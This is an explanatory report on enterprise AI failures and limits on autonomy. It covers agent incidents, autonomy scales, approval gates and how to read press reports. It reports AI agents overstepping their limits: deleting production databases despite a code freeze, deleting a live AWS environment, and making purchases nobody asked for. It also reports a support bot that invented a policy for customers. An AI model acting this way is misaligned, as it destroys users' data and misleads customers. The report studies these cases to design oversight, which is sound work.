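# Reported failures of enterprise AI deployments and how limits on autonomy address them

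## What enterprise AI systems do and what it means to limit their autonomy

An enterprise AI deployment is an AI system that an organisation uses in its own operations or provides to its customers. Examples include a shop's support chatbot, a tool that drafts reports for consultants, a program that scores benefit claims, and a coding tool that changes a company's live software. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the same survey, puts the share of firms using AI in a business function at 18%, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight.

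In an enterprise AI deployment, people may still make every decision, or none. Autonomy is the extent to which the system decides and acts without a person taking part. An autonomy limit is any rule or technical restriction on what the system may do without a person. A limit can remove a tool, require someone's approval or cap an amount. For example, a refund system might pay claims up to $50 and pass larger ones to staff. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is. A developer can make a very capable system consult its user before each step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task.

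### Four kinds of deployment

It helps to sort deployments by what a mistake does, since that largely settles who can still catch it.

When a chatbot answers customers, its mistakes are wrong statements that the customer usually cannot check. A support bot at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, signed its replies "Sam" and explained a login bug as the intended effect of a single-device policy that did not exist. Customers took the reply for an official statement, complained in public and, by some reports, cancelled their subscriptions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) includes the case among 695 incidents collected from two public repositories.

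An assistant that drafts for staff is safer in principle, because a wrong draft does nothing until an employee uses it. This protection depends on how well the employee checks the draft. The consultancy Deloitte produced an A$440,000 report containing fabricated research and quotes, which were discovered only after publication.

Other systems score or decide cases, such as who qualifies for a benefit, who gets credit, or whose job application goes forward. A mistake can affect someone who doesn't know a system was involved, and it is repeated for everyone whose case looks similar. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The example comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's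 privacy watchdog for its own institutions. Some of these systems apply fixed rules and involve no AI, but a wrong rule can harm people in much the same way as a wrong model. People also tend to accept an automated system's output with too little checking, which is called automation bias. Where this bias is strong, a system that only recommends is in effect making the decision. Police officers in Durham made the final decisions when using an algorithm that rated suspects' risk of reoffending, but in practice they frequently followed the rating.

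An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses software tools to take several steps toward a goal. Because it can act, its mistakes can delete data or spend money. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a founder's production database, although the founder had ordered a freeze on all changes. (Production systems and data are the live ones that a business and its customers depend on, as opposed to test copies.) The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete. In a smaller incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card.

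These categories describe how an organisation uses a system, and that use can change without a new purchase. For example, a support chatbot becomes an agent when someone connects it to the refund system.

### The parts of an agent

Ordinary automation follows a script written in advance. An agent instead works in a loop, planning the steps, carrying one out, looking at the result and adjusting the plan. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, illustrates this with an agent asked to submit the receipts from a business trip. If the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent may stop and ask whether it should look up the company's policy, then carry on.

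Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives a fuller inventory of the components in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). In plain words, and with the expense claim as the example, the main ones are these:

- The model, usually a large language model, interprets the receipts and works out what to do next.
- The instructions, written in ordinary language, set the agent's role and its restrictions, such as "flag anything over a hundred dollars".
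- The memory keeps information from earlier steps or earlier sessions, and may include company documents.
- The tools connect the model to other software. Without them it can read a receipt but cannot file it.
- The controls restrict what the agent does. They include access permissions, automatic checks on its behaviour, and requirements that a person approve certain actions.
- The logs record what the agent did, so that somebody can reconstruct it afterwards.

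A company that deploys an agent often buys the model from someone else and has little control over how it behaves, but far more control over the agent's tools, its permissions and the approvals it needs. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) treat agent failures as system failures because the model's behaviour does damage only in combination with the passwords, tools and authority that somebody gave it.

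Experimental evidence supports this view. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the Replit incident offline in two versions. In both, an agent had to fix a bug in a demonstration application during a code freeze, and running the software's tests was a natural way to check the fix. In one version the tests wiped and recreated a table in the production database, and in the other they used a temporary database. Current models destroyed the production records in about half of the sessions where the tests used the production database, and in none of the 15 sessions where they used the temporary one. The models and the task were the same in both versions, and only the ability of an ordinary step to reach the live data differed. Security engineers have a long-standing rule for such situations, called least privilege, which gives a person or program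 only the access its task needs.

### Action-space and autonomy

An agent can be risky because of its action-space or its autonomy, and people don't usually distinguish the two when they call an agent "powerful" or "autonomous". The action-space is the set of actions a system can take, fixed by its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it decides and acts without a person. An agent can have a large action-space and very little autonomy, or the reverse.

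A mail-order company might have two agents working on its customer database. The reporting agent may only read the database. Every night, without supervision, it counts the active customers and posts the figure on a page that the purchasing department uses to order stock. The clean-up agent looks for duplicate records and may delete them, but a clerk must approve each deletion. The clean-up agent therefore has a larger action-space than the reporting agent but much less autonomy.

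Both agents can make mistakes. If the reporting agent starts counting closed accounts as active, the customer records stay intact, but the company orders too much stock until someone asks why the warehouse is full. If the clean-up agent mistakes a father and son with the same name for one customer, the clerk can refuse the deletion, but a clerk who approves it out of habit will delete the son's order history.

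The remedies differ too. The reporting agent cannot change records, so somebody has to check its figures. The company could shrink the clean-up agent's action-space by letting it mark duplicates but not delete them, which would make even a careless approval easy to reverse.

Read-only access can still cause harm, because an agent that can read personal data and also send messages can leak what it reads. Even so, the distinction between read and write access works well in real systems. IMDA illustrates it with a software-engineering agent. With a small action-space and high autonomy, the agent can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but cannot write. With a large action-space and low autonomy, it browses the web and modifies files, with a person approving each step. A large action-space combined with high autonomy calls for the most care, as when an agent browses, writes code, runs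 tests and deploys the result by itself.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) uses "authority" for roughly what IMDA calls action-space, but also includes permission to make binding commitments on the organisation's behalf. This addition is useful for chatbots because, when a company has to honour its bot's promises, making a promise counts as an action even if the bot can only send text.

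### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, as the clerk who approves the deletions does. A human on the loop watches the system act and can intervene. People use both phrases loosely, and sometimes say a manager is "in the loop" if he or she could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the two roles more clearly by whether the process can produce its result without the person. They compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch.

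A practical version of the test is to ask what happens when the clerk goes home. Under the company's current rule, the deletions stop. If the company changed the rule so that each deletion went through after ten minutes unless the clerk objected, the screen might look almost the same and the clerk might do the same work, but the deletions would continue overnight. The clerk would have moved from in the loop to on the loop. Someone who reads the logs once a week is also on the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, though that person can only correct how the agent behaves in future, because the deletions in the log have already happened.

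The clean-up agent has to wait at an approval gate, a point in a workflow where the system must stop until a person or an automated check lets it continue. People may approve requests without examining them, and their attention declines as requests accumulate, which is known as approval fatigue. Several arrangements fall between having a person approve every action and having one only observe, and Feng and colleagues are among those who have organized them into numbered levels. A company can also test how an agent would do with less supervision by running it in shadow mode, in which the agent works on real cases while people still make every decision, and the company compares the agent's results with theirs.

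### Three kinds of failure

Overreach is when a system takes an action that its task did not call for or its users did not authorise, as with the eggs. An unmonitored error is a mistake that repeats or persists because nobody checks the output, as with the customer count. The remaining kind of failure is when a system makes a false statement or promise to customers and harms those who rely on it, as Cursor's bot did.

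One incident can be all of these. A support bot that offers refunds the company never authorised has both overreached and made a false promise. If this goes on for a month before anyone reads the transcripts, it is also an unmonitored error. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had the same difficulty sorting their 695 incidents into 12 finer categories, and they let an incident carry several labels. Their largest category, with 261 incidents, is close to overreach. It covers cases where the system reached further or did more than the user understood they had delegated. The count includes only incidents that people reported and the repositories recorded. It cannot be used to estimate how often deployed systems overreach, because nobody knows how many ran without incident.

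Most of the harm agents have done seems to have ordinary causes. Wang, Alam and colleagues found 72 reported agent incidents with real-world harm, and 62 of them involved no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23 incidents) and taking a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require (21). The most common harm was lost data.

### Why organisations grant autonomy at all

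Requiring careful human approval for every action would have prevented many of these incidents, but it would also have removed most of the benefit. An agent that stops at each question saves little time, and an organisation that pays people to repeat the agent's work saves little money. Dayos, a Singapore automation company whose case IMDA publishes, replaced its IT ticketing software with an agent. Retiring the old software cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year, though that figure does not measure the value of the agent's autonomy. About 60% of the tickets, such as password resets, now close without an engineer, which saves time that engineers would otherwise spend approving each step.

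The number of actions to review is the harder constraint. Suppose the company automated clean-up because it was tedious, and the agent now proposes 2,000 deletions a day. If the clerk spends a minute on each, reviewing them takes about 33 hours, which is a full day's work for four or five people. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "impractical at scale", and the World Economic Forum warns that frequent checkpoints in high-volume settings may become routine approvals.

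Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed about a million tool calls, the individual actions that its customers' agents take through software. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, where the number of steps makes it less practical to approve each one. Only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figures come from one provider and rely on its own model's classifications, and the data did not always show whether a person reviewed the work later.

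People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users were still watching but had switched from approving each step to intervening when needed. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many interruptions came in time.

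## Working out from press reports what actually failed

Most evidence about how enterprise AI deployments have failed comes from the news. Reporters are usually right that something broke, but they have more trouble establishing what part an AI system played. Without knowing that, nobody can tell whether limiting what the system could do alone would have helped.

### How a failure reaches the press

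Many agent failures become public because the people affected write about them. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code when the agent destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates it could safely delete. Grigorev later wrote that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed the safety checks himself by letting it make and carry out changes from start to finish.

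A post like this has first-hand detail, but the victim is often also the person who gave the agent its permissions, and may not be as frank about that as Grigorev. An early post can also make the loss look permanent when it isn't (Grigorev later got the data back with help from Amazon's support team). Posts also miss failures that the victims don't notice. A developer soon finds out that a database is gone, but a person wrongly denied a benefit by a scoring program may never learn that the program exists.

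Leaked documents show what managers thought before the company had settled on a public explanation. But they are often drafts written before anyone had finished investigating, and the leaker chooses which ones the reporter sees. Leakers may also have other quarrels with the company. Some of the Amazon employees who spoke to the Financial Times about AI outages doubted that the tools were much use for most of their work, while the company was pressing for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Such disagreements are a reason to look for a second source, but not to dismiss the employees' accounts.

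Court files contain dated documents and sometimes sworn testimony, which the other side has had a chance to challenge. A reporter who has read only the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, has seen one side's allegations and not the court's findings, which appear in the judgment. Courts also hear only the disputes in which somebody lost enough to sue and did not settle. They decide whether the company owes the customer money, and may not need to work out why the software behaved as it did.

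A company's own statement comes from people who have the logs but also have the most to lose, so readers need to check exactly what each sentence covers. For example, a company can truthfully deny that AI-written code caused an outage when an engineer caused it by following bad advice from an AI tool.

Most readers get these accounts from someone citing the original report, and claims tend to get stronger with each retelling. Rogelberg (2026), citing the Financial Times, wrote that Amazon had held a "mandatory" meeting about its outages. The Financial Times itself reported that an executive had asked staff to attend a meeting that is normally optional.

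### Five questions for any report

1. What did the system do? Deleting a database, giving an engineer advice and finding a security flaw are very different acts, and reporters describe all of them as "AI-related".
2. What authority did it have? This covers its tools and permissions, and whether its statements could bind the organisation.
3. Who could have stopped it? There may have been a person in the loop, a person on the loop or nobody. If there was a person, it matters whether he or she had the time and information to refuse.
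4. How long until someone noticed? Reports usually give the length of the outage, which is a different number.
5. Who bore the harm? The people a report quotes are not always the ones who lost most.

Press reports often omit one or two of the answers. It is better to mark these "unknown" than to fill them in from the headline.

### Kiro and the cloud outage of December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". In a rebuttal the next day, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the interruption had affected one service in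 one of AWS's 39 regions.

The two accounts agree more than their tone suggests. In its rebuttal, Amazon did not dispute that Kiro had deleted the environment. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. Amazon said that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Together, these statements imply that Kiro also had broader access than expected.

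At least two people could have stopped the change. By default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting, Amazon said, and a change of this sort would normally need a second person's approval, which the engineers did not require. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention". It is unclear whether an engineer had switched off Kiro's requests, leaving no approval gate, or had approved them without much thought, in which case the gate existed but failed. An organisation learning from the case would want to know which of these happened.

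How long it took someone to notice is also unknown. The interruption affected users of AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for analysing cloud bills, in parts of mainland China. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it.

Amazon said that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon is right about the permissions, but an engineer working by hand would have had to decide to delete a live environment, and by the employee's account no person made that decision here. The label matters little to someone setting limits, who would treat the excess permissions as a fault in the action-space and the missing second approval as too much autonomy. Amazon's own response included mandatory peer review for production access, which is a limit on autonomy.

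The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools. Amazon told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the earlier incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, Amazon then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are hard to reconcile, but both can be true if something went wrong inside Amazon that AWS customers never saw.

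### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. The longest lasted nearly six hours and left customers unable to check out, see their account details or look up prices. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, in the Financial Times, quoted Amazon's briefing note for a meeting about the problem. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single change could break a lot. The factors it listed included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

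Someone then removed the reference to AI before the meeting. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, credits the Financial Times with discovering this, while Nolan, writing for the same magazine six days later, credits CNBC. A manager might remove such a line because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong, and we cannot tell which from the deletion alone.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon maintained that the cause was still "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. Last Week in AWS, a publication about Amazon's cloud, mocked the distinction between bad code and bad advice, but the distinction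 matters for choosing a limit. An engineer had to act on the advice, so the failure got past a human check, and taking permissions away from the AI tool would not have prevented it.

More internal documents appeared in Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, and NDTV reported figures from them for two of the outages. The table shows the answers to the five questions for each of these two outages. It assumes that the 2 March outage, which involved Amazon's assistant Q according to the documents, is the one that Amazon blamed on the wiki.

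| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system do? | Q gave an engineer bad advice, and customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout | No AI role reported; someone deployed a faulty change |
| What authority did it have? | It could advise | Does not apply |
| Who could have stopped it? | The engineer, and anyone reviewing the change | Reviewers, but the change bypassed the formal approval process |
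| How long until someone noticed? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who bore the harm? | Customers and sellers, with about 120,000 lost orders | Customers and sellers, with about 6.3 million lost orders |

The outage with a reported AI contribution accounts for about 2% of the orders lost in the two incidents. The six-hour outage was the other one, on 5 March. In Roytburg's full headline, the website "crashes from 'inaccurate advice'" that an agent took from an old wiki, which seems to combine the cause of one incident with the effects of the other.

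Amazon's response is also disputed. The Financial Times, citing the briefing note, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Yet according to Business Insider's documents, Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 critical systems, which requires engineers to get two people to review each change and to document it in an approval tool. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, called this "controlled friction".

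Most of these accounts fit together if the two-reviewer rule applies to every change in those systems, whether or not an AI tool was involved, as it seems to. Amazon could then add approvals for everyone and still deny adding any specifically for users of AI tools. The senior sign-off remains unconfirmed, but Wharton's commentary *Governing AI Agents* states it as fact and uses it to support advising other companies to do the same. That advice may be sound. The March outages are decent evidence for reviewing critical changes of any origin, but rather weak evidence about AI.

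### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email service, US air traffic, several large banks, Apple and the internal network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information. Suspicion fell on AI almost at once. On 17 November Fortune ran a headline about bank accounts and airline tickets being "under attack from rogue AI".

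Officials ruled out a cyberattack, and within a day the main explanation was that organisations had rushed to install fixes (patches) for security flaws, which advanced AI models were finding far faster than before, and that some of the patches had broken things. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats this account from The Washington Sun, whose sources were three unnamed people familiar with private talks between bank executives, the NSA and members of Congress. The patching workload had certainly grown. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

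Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, gave the same account of overloaded systems and hasty updates, but the headline alone would have given readers a different impression. By contrast, the fact-checking site Crosscheck (2026), in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?*, rated the Sun's central claim misleading, saying that official explanations from the aviation regulator, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it.

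Better evidence arrived later, but its quality varies by outage. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked botched patches to the NSA and bank failures. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reported on 24 November that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, had given patching as the cause. Moynihan had access to the facts and little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation, so the patch account is fairly solid for Bank of America. For the NSA, it rests on people outside the agency. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) gives different causes for two of the largest failures. Microsoft blamed two software bugs, one of which had gone undetected for three months. The air traffic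 failure, which led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights, came from a router in Arkansas. Either failure could still have some connection to patching, but it would be unsafe to assume so.

On this account of the bank outages, AI found flaws and people decided to fix them quickly. It is less clear how much authority the AI tools had. Betz attributes the outages to "real-time AI cybersecurity patching", which could mean patches that AI made necessary or patches that AI installed. Forlini also found it hard to tell how responsibility was divided, since a tool might have recommended changes in bulk that a person then approved without proper vetting.

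The people who approved a bad patch were the ones who could have stopped it. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that an approver sees the recommendation but not the other systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit the flaws it fixes in the meantime. The people harmed were bank customers, who couldn't get at their money and presumably noticed quickly.

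If AI only found the flaws, no limit on its autonomy would have prevented these outages, unless it stopped the AI from looking for flaws. The remedies would be testing patches and rolling them out more slowly, though both leave known flaws open for longer. If an AI tool was choosing or installing patches by itself, an approval gate would be relevant, but the approver would need to see more than the tool's recommendation.

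### Incident counts

Incident totals may not resolve the difficulty of interpreting individual reports, because the entries behind them can omit important details. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents from news articles. A typical entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, describes how a coding agent deleted a rental-software company's data. The monitor labels both the entry's summary and its explanation of why the event counts as an incident as AI-generated. They cover what the agent did and who was harmed, but not what permissions the agent had.

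The AI Incident Database, maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, editors decide whether to accept it, and they group all articles about the same event. The database includes alleged harms and near misses.

The totals depend heavily on definitions. The OECD counts events in which the use of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, including disruption of critical infrastructure. The November bank failures could qualify under that wording, even if AI only found flaws. They would not qualify for Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera is a security company that sells a product for controlling agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. That is a reason to check what the company counted as damage, though it does not make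 the cases false. Cyera's total is about three times the 62 attacker-free incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues found. Different sources, dates and inclusion rules could easily explain the gap.

These totals can't be converted into failure rates without knowing how many agents were in use or, better, how many actions they took. Suppose Cyera's 188 cases were every such case in one year. If organisations were running 20,000 agents, about 1% of them would have caused damage. If they were running 20 million, about one in 100,000 would have. A manager deciding whether to deploy an agent would draw opposite conclusions from those two rates. The true number of failures is also unknown, because companies have good reason to keep quiet about those that no outsider noticed. A rising count may mean that agents are getting worse, that more of them are running or that journalists have become more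 interested.

Only the organisations deploying the systems could calculate an incident rate. Amazon has said it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* points out that Amazon has released no data that would let anyone else check. The useful comparison would be between incidents per thousand AI-assisted changes and incidents per thousand other changes, on systems of similar importance. Any company that records which of its changes had AI help can make it.

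Incident collections show which kinds of failure are possible, and the better-documented cases show which missing limit allowed each failure.

### Surveys of firms

A survey can report failures as a share of the firms asked, but that share is often unhelpful. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) is a TechRadar story about a survey of British companies. TechRadar tagged it with Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI systems. According to the headline, the agents had "affected their business or their customers", which could describe an agent that emailed the wrong client or one that wiped a database. The word "rogue" also puts the blame on the software instead of the firm that set its permissions, although the firm will usually still have to answer for the harm.

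Even with a perfect sample and a precise question, "over half of firms" would be a poor guide to how often agents fail, because firms run different numbers of them. Suppose each agent has a 0.5% chance of a harmful failure in a given year, independently of the others. A firm with one agent then has a 0.5% chance of having a failure to report, while a firm with 150 agents has a chance of 1 − 0.995<sup>150</sup>, or about 53%. A headline figure of over half could therefore come from firms with many agents that rarely fail, or from firms with two or three that fail often.

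Such a figure would be more usable if it came with the respondents' job titles, the wording of the question, and the number of agents each firm was running. Job titles matter because a head of security and a marketing manager at the same company may give different answers about the same year.

### Projects that fail without harming anyone

Two other figures that often appear alongside the incident counts measure something different. One is a forecast by the research firm Gartner, which predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner published the forecast with a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll was about how much their organisations had invested.

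The other figure, that 95% of generative AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by the NANDA project at MIT. The report draws on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. It counted a tool as a success only if users or executives said it had produced a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit. The sample was small and partly recruited at conferences, and success was judged more by opinion than by financial records.

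The popular version also misreads the result. The researchers reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production. On these figures, 5 in every 20 organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, so the failure rate for pilots is closer to 75% than to 95%.

A pilot that produces nothing wastes money, but it doesn't delete records or mislead customers, and an approval gate won't make it useful. Limits can add to this kind of failure because approvals take time. Unproductive pilots and harmful actions overlap in Gartner's third reason, inadequate risk controls. A company that cancels an agent because it can't find a safe way to let it act has a problem with autonomy limits, even though no incident occurred.

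## Choosing the task and the starting level of autonomy

Some tasks don't need an agent. The World Economic Forum suggests asking whether someone can define success without specifying every step. If a shop refunds any unopened item returned within 30 days, a short script can apply the rule the same way every time. An agent becomes useful when customers describe problems in their own words and the system has to work out which records to check. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, suggests dropping the parts that have little value as another option for repetitive work.

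For a first agent, the World Economic Forum recommends work where mistakes are minor and reversible, and where staff already agree on what a good result looks like. Without that agreement, nobody can tell whether the agent is doing well enough to be given more autonomy. Often an employee builds an agent for their own work and colleagues start using it, so the organization never chooses the task. The Forum recommends formally reviewing such an agent once it interacts with company systems, works across teams or takes consequential actions.

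### What the scales measure

Numbered scales of autonomy are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea machines operated from a distance. Among the newer scales, Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role left to the user. They illustrate each level with an agent that helps someone study the economic impact of generative AI:

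1. As an operator, the user plans and does the work. The agent helps on request, for example by summarising a report the user has open.
2. As a collaborator, the user splits the plan with the agent and can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may not be able to take over.
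4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

IMDA draws on this work but uses four degrees of human involvement, based on which actions need approval. At the lowest level of autonomy, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment or database change. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as a payment over a set amount. At the highest, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its work afterwards. IMDA also counts instructions as part of autonomy, so an agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgment.

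Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, describe a five-level autonomy scale for the company in *Separating Capability from Permission*. At A1 ("hands on") the agent does a single task when a person calls it, and at A2 ("instructions on") it gives advice and people do everything else. At A3 ("eyes on") it acts under supervision, with a safeguard such as approval or reversibility. At A4 ("mind on") people set only goals and constraints, and at A5 ("mind off") they set only policies. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) defines five levels of readiness. An experimental agent stays in a test environment, an assisted one summarises information, a supervised one prepares actions for approval, a controlled one carries out limited actions, and an assured one runs whole workflows under continuous monitoring. Sure advises most companies to begin with assisted and supervised agents.

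Which of two agents is more autonomous can depend on the scale. The table shows where the mail-order company's agents fall on each scale. The reporting agent runs unsupervised but only reads the database, while the clean-up agent can make deletions but needs a clerk's approval for each one.

| Scale | Reporting agent | Clean-up agent |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Observer (5 of 5) | Approver (4 of 5) |
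| IMDA | Agent operates, human observes (4 of 4) | Agent and human collaborate (2 of 4) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Instructions on (A2) | Eyes on (A3) |
| Sure | Assisted (level 1) | Supervised (level 2) |

These placements are approximate because none of the scales covers the two agents exactly, but the order of the agents clearly reverses between scales. Feng and colleagues and IMDA place the unsupervised agent higher because they rank agents by how little people take part, while Zheng and colleagues and Sure give more weight to what the agent may do and so place the one that deletes records higher.

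What a scale of autonomy measures matters when an agent's level determines how closely it is reviewed. At the drug company MSD, whose case IMDA publishes, agents at lower levels get a light review, and those at higher levels go to the company's technical architects. MSD's levels take permissions into account. A company that copied the process but based its levels on human involvement might examine a reporting agent closely and give only a light review to one that deletes customer records.

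Recording two numbers, one for autonomy and one for agency, is safer. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) keeps the five user roles and adds five levels of "agency", which roughly means the set of actions open to the agent. The levels run from a model that can only work on the text it is given to an agent that makes changes that are hard to undo. On this grid, the reporting agent has an autonomy of 5 and an agency of 3, and the clean-up agent has 4 and 5. Feng and colleagues treat the two dimensions as independent, but Safin and Balta argue that they are linked in practice, because people catch fewer mistakes as autonomy rises and so can rely on the agent only for a narrower set of actions.

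### Permission and capability

These scales share the idea that an agent can be able to do something without being allowed to do it. Sure gives the example of a finance agent asked to pay a known supplier $75,000. The bank details are on file and the agent can prepare the payment correctly, but company policy requires a further approval above $50,000, so the agent should hold the payment.

Zheng and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure. They rate a system's technical capability from C1 to C5, which sets the highest level of autonomy it could have. If necessary, they then lower that level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system needs a redesign before anyone uses it.

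Zheng and colleagues apply this to two systems at ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work towards a goal unsupervised, but the company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential repairs, because a bad repair can corrupt other systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and wrongly sized equipment is very hard to correct once it is down a well. Both decisions seem sensible, but Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether different reviewers would assign the same levels.

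It is less clear that general capability should cap autonomy. Zheng and colleagues put a simple pattern-recognition model at C1, which would limit it to A1, where a person calls it for each task. Yet Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, use card-fraud detection as their example of the highest of five autonomy tiers. A fraud model approves or declines a payment within milliseconds under preset rules, too fast for a person to review each decision. It can't plan or use tools, but it doesn't need to. A better cap would be the system's reliability on the particular task, which fits Feng and colleagues' view that a weak agent can safely run alone on simple work.

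Feng and colleagues propose measuring this by running the agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually adding user involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. They would use the result to assign the agent's level, but it is better to treat it as a ceiling. Even if an agent passes every test alone, the organisation still has to decide what happens when the agent fails.

### The factors that should set the level

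IMDA separates how bad a failure would be from how likely it is, and lists factors for each. Reversibility probably deserves the most weight, because it determines whether anyone can correct a mistake that got past every check. An agent can rebook a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it can't take back an email to a customer. Some actions, such as agreeing to a sale, are easy to undo in the software but hard to undo in law. Safin and Balta point out that reversibility depends on the action and not on who authorised it, so a clerk's approval may make a wrong deletion less likely but doesn't make it easier to undo.

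The scope of an agent's actions also affects how severe a failure can be. An agent with a few fixed tools can do less damage than one that operates a computer through its screen, which can do nearly anything an employee could do on that computer. Access to sensitive data makes failures more serious even for an agent that only reads, particularly if its memory carries information from one session to the next.

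Exposure to outside content can make a failure more likely and worse. An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an email for the agent to follow, which is known as prompt injection. An agent connected to outside systems can also leak data to them or overload them with requests.

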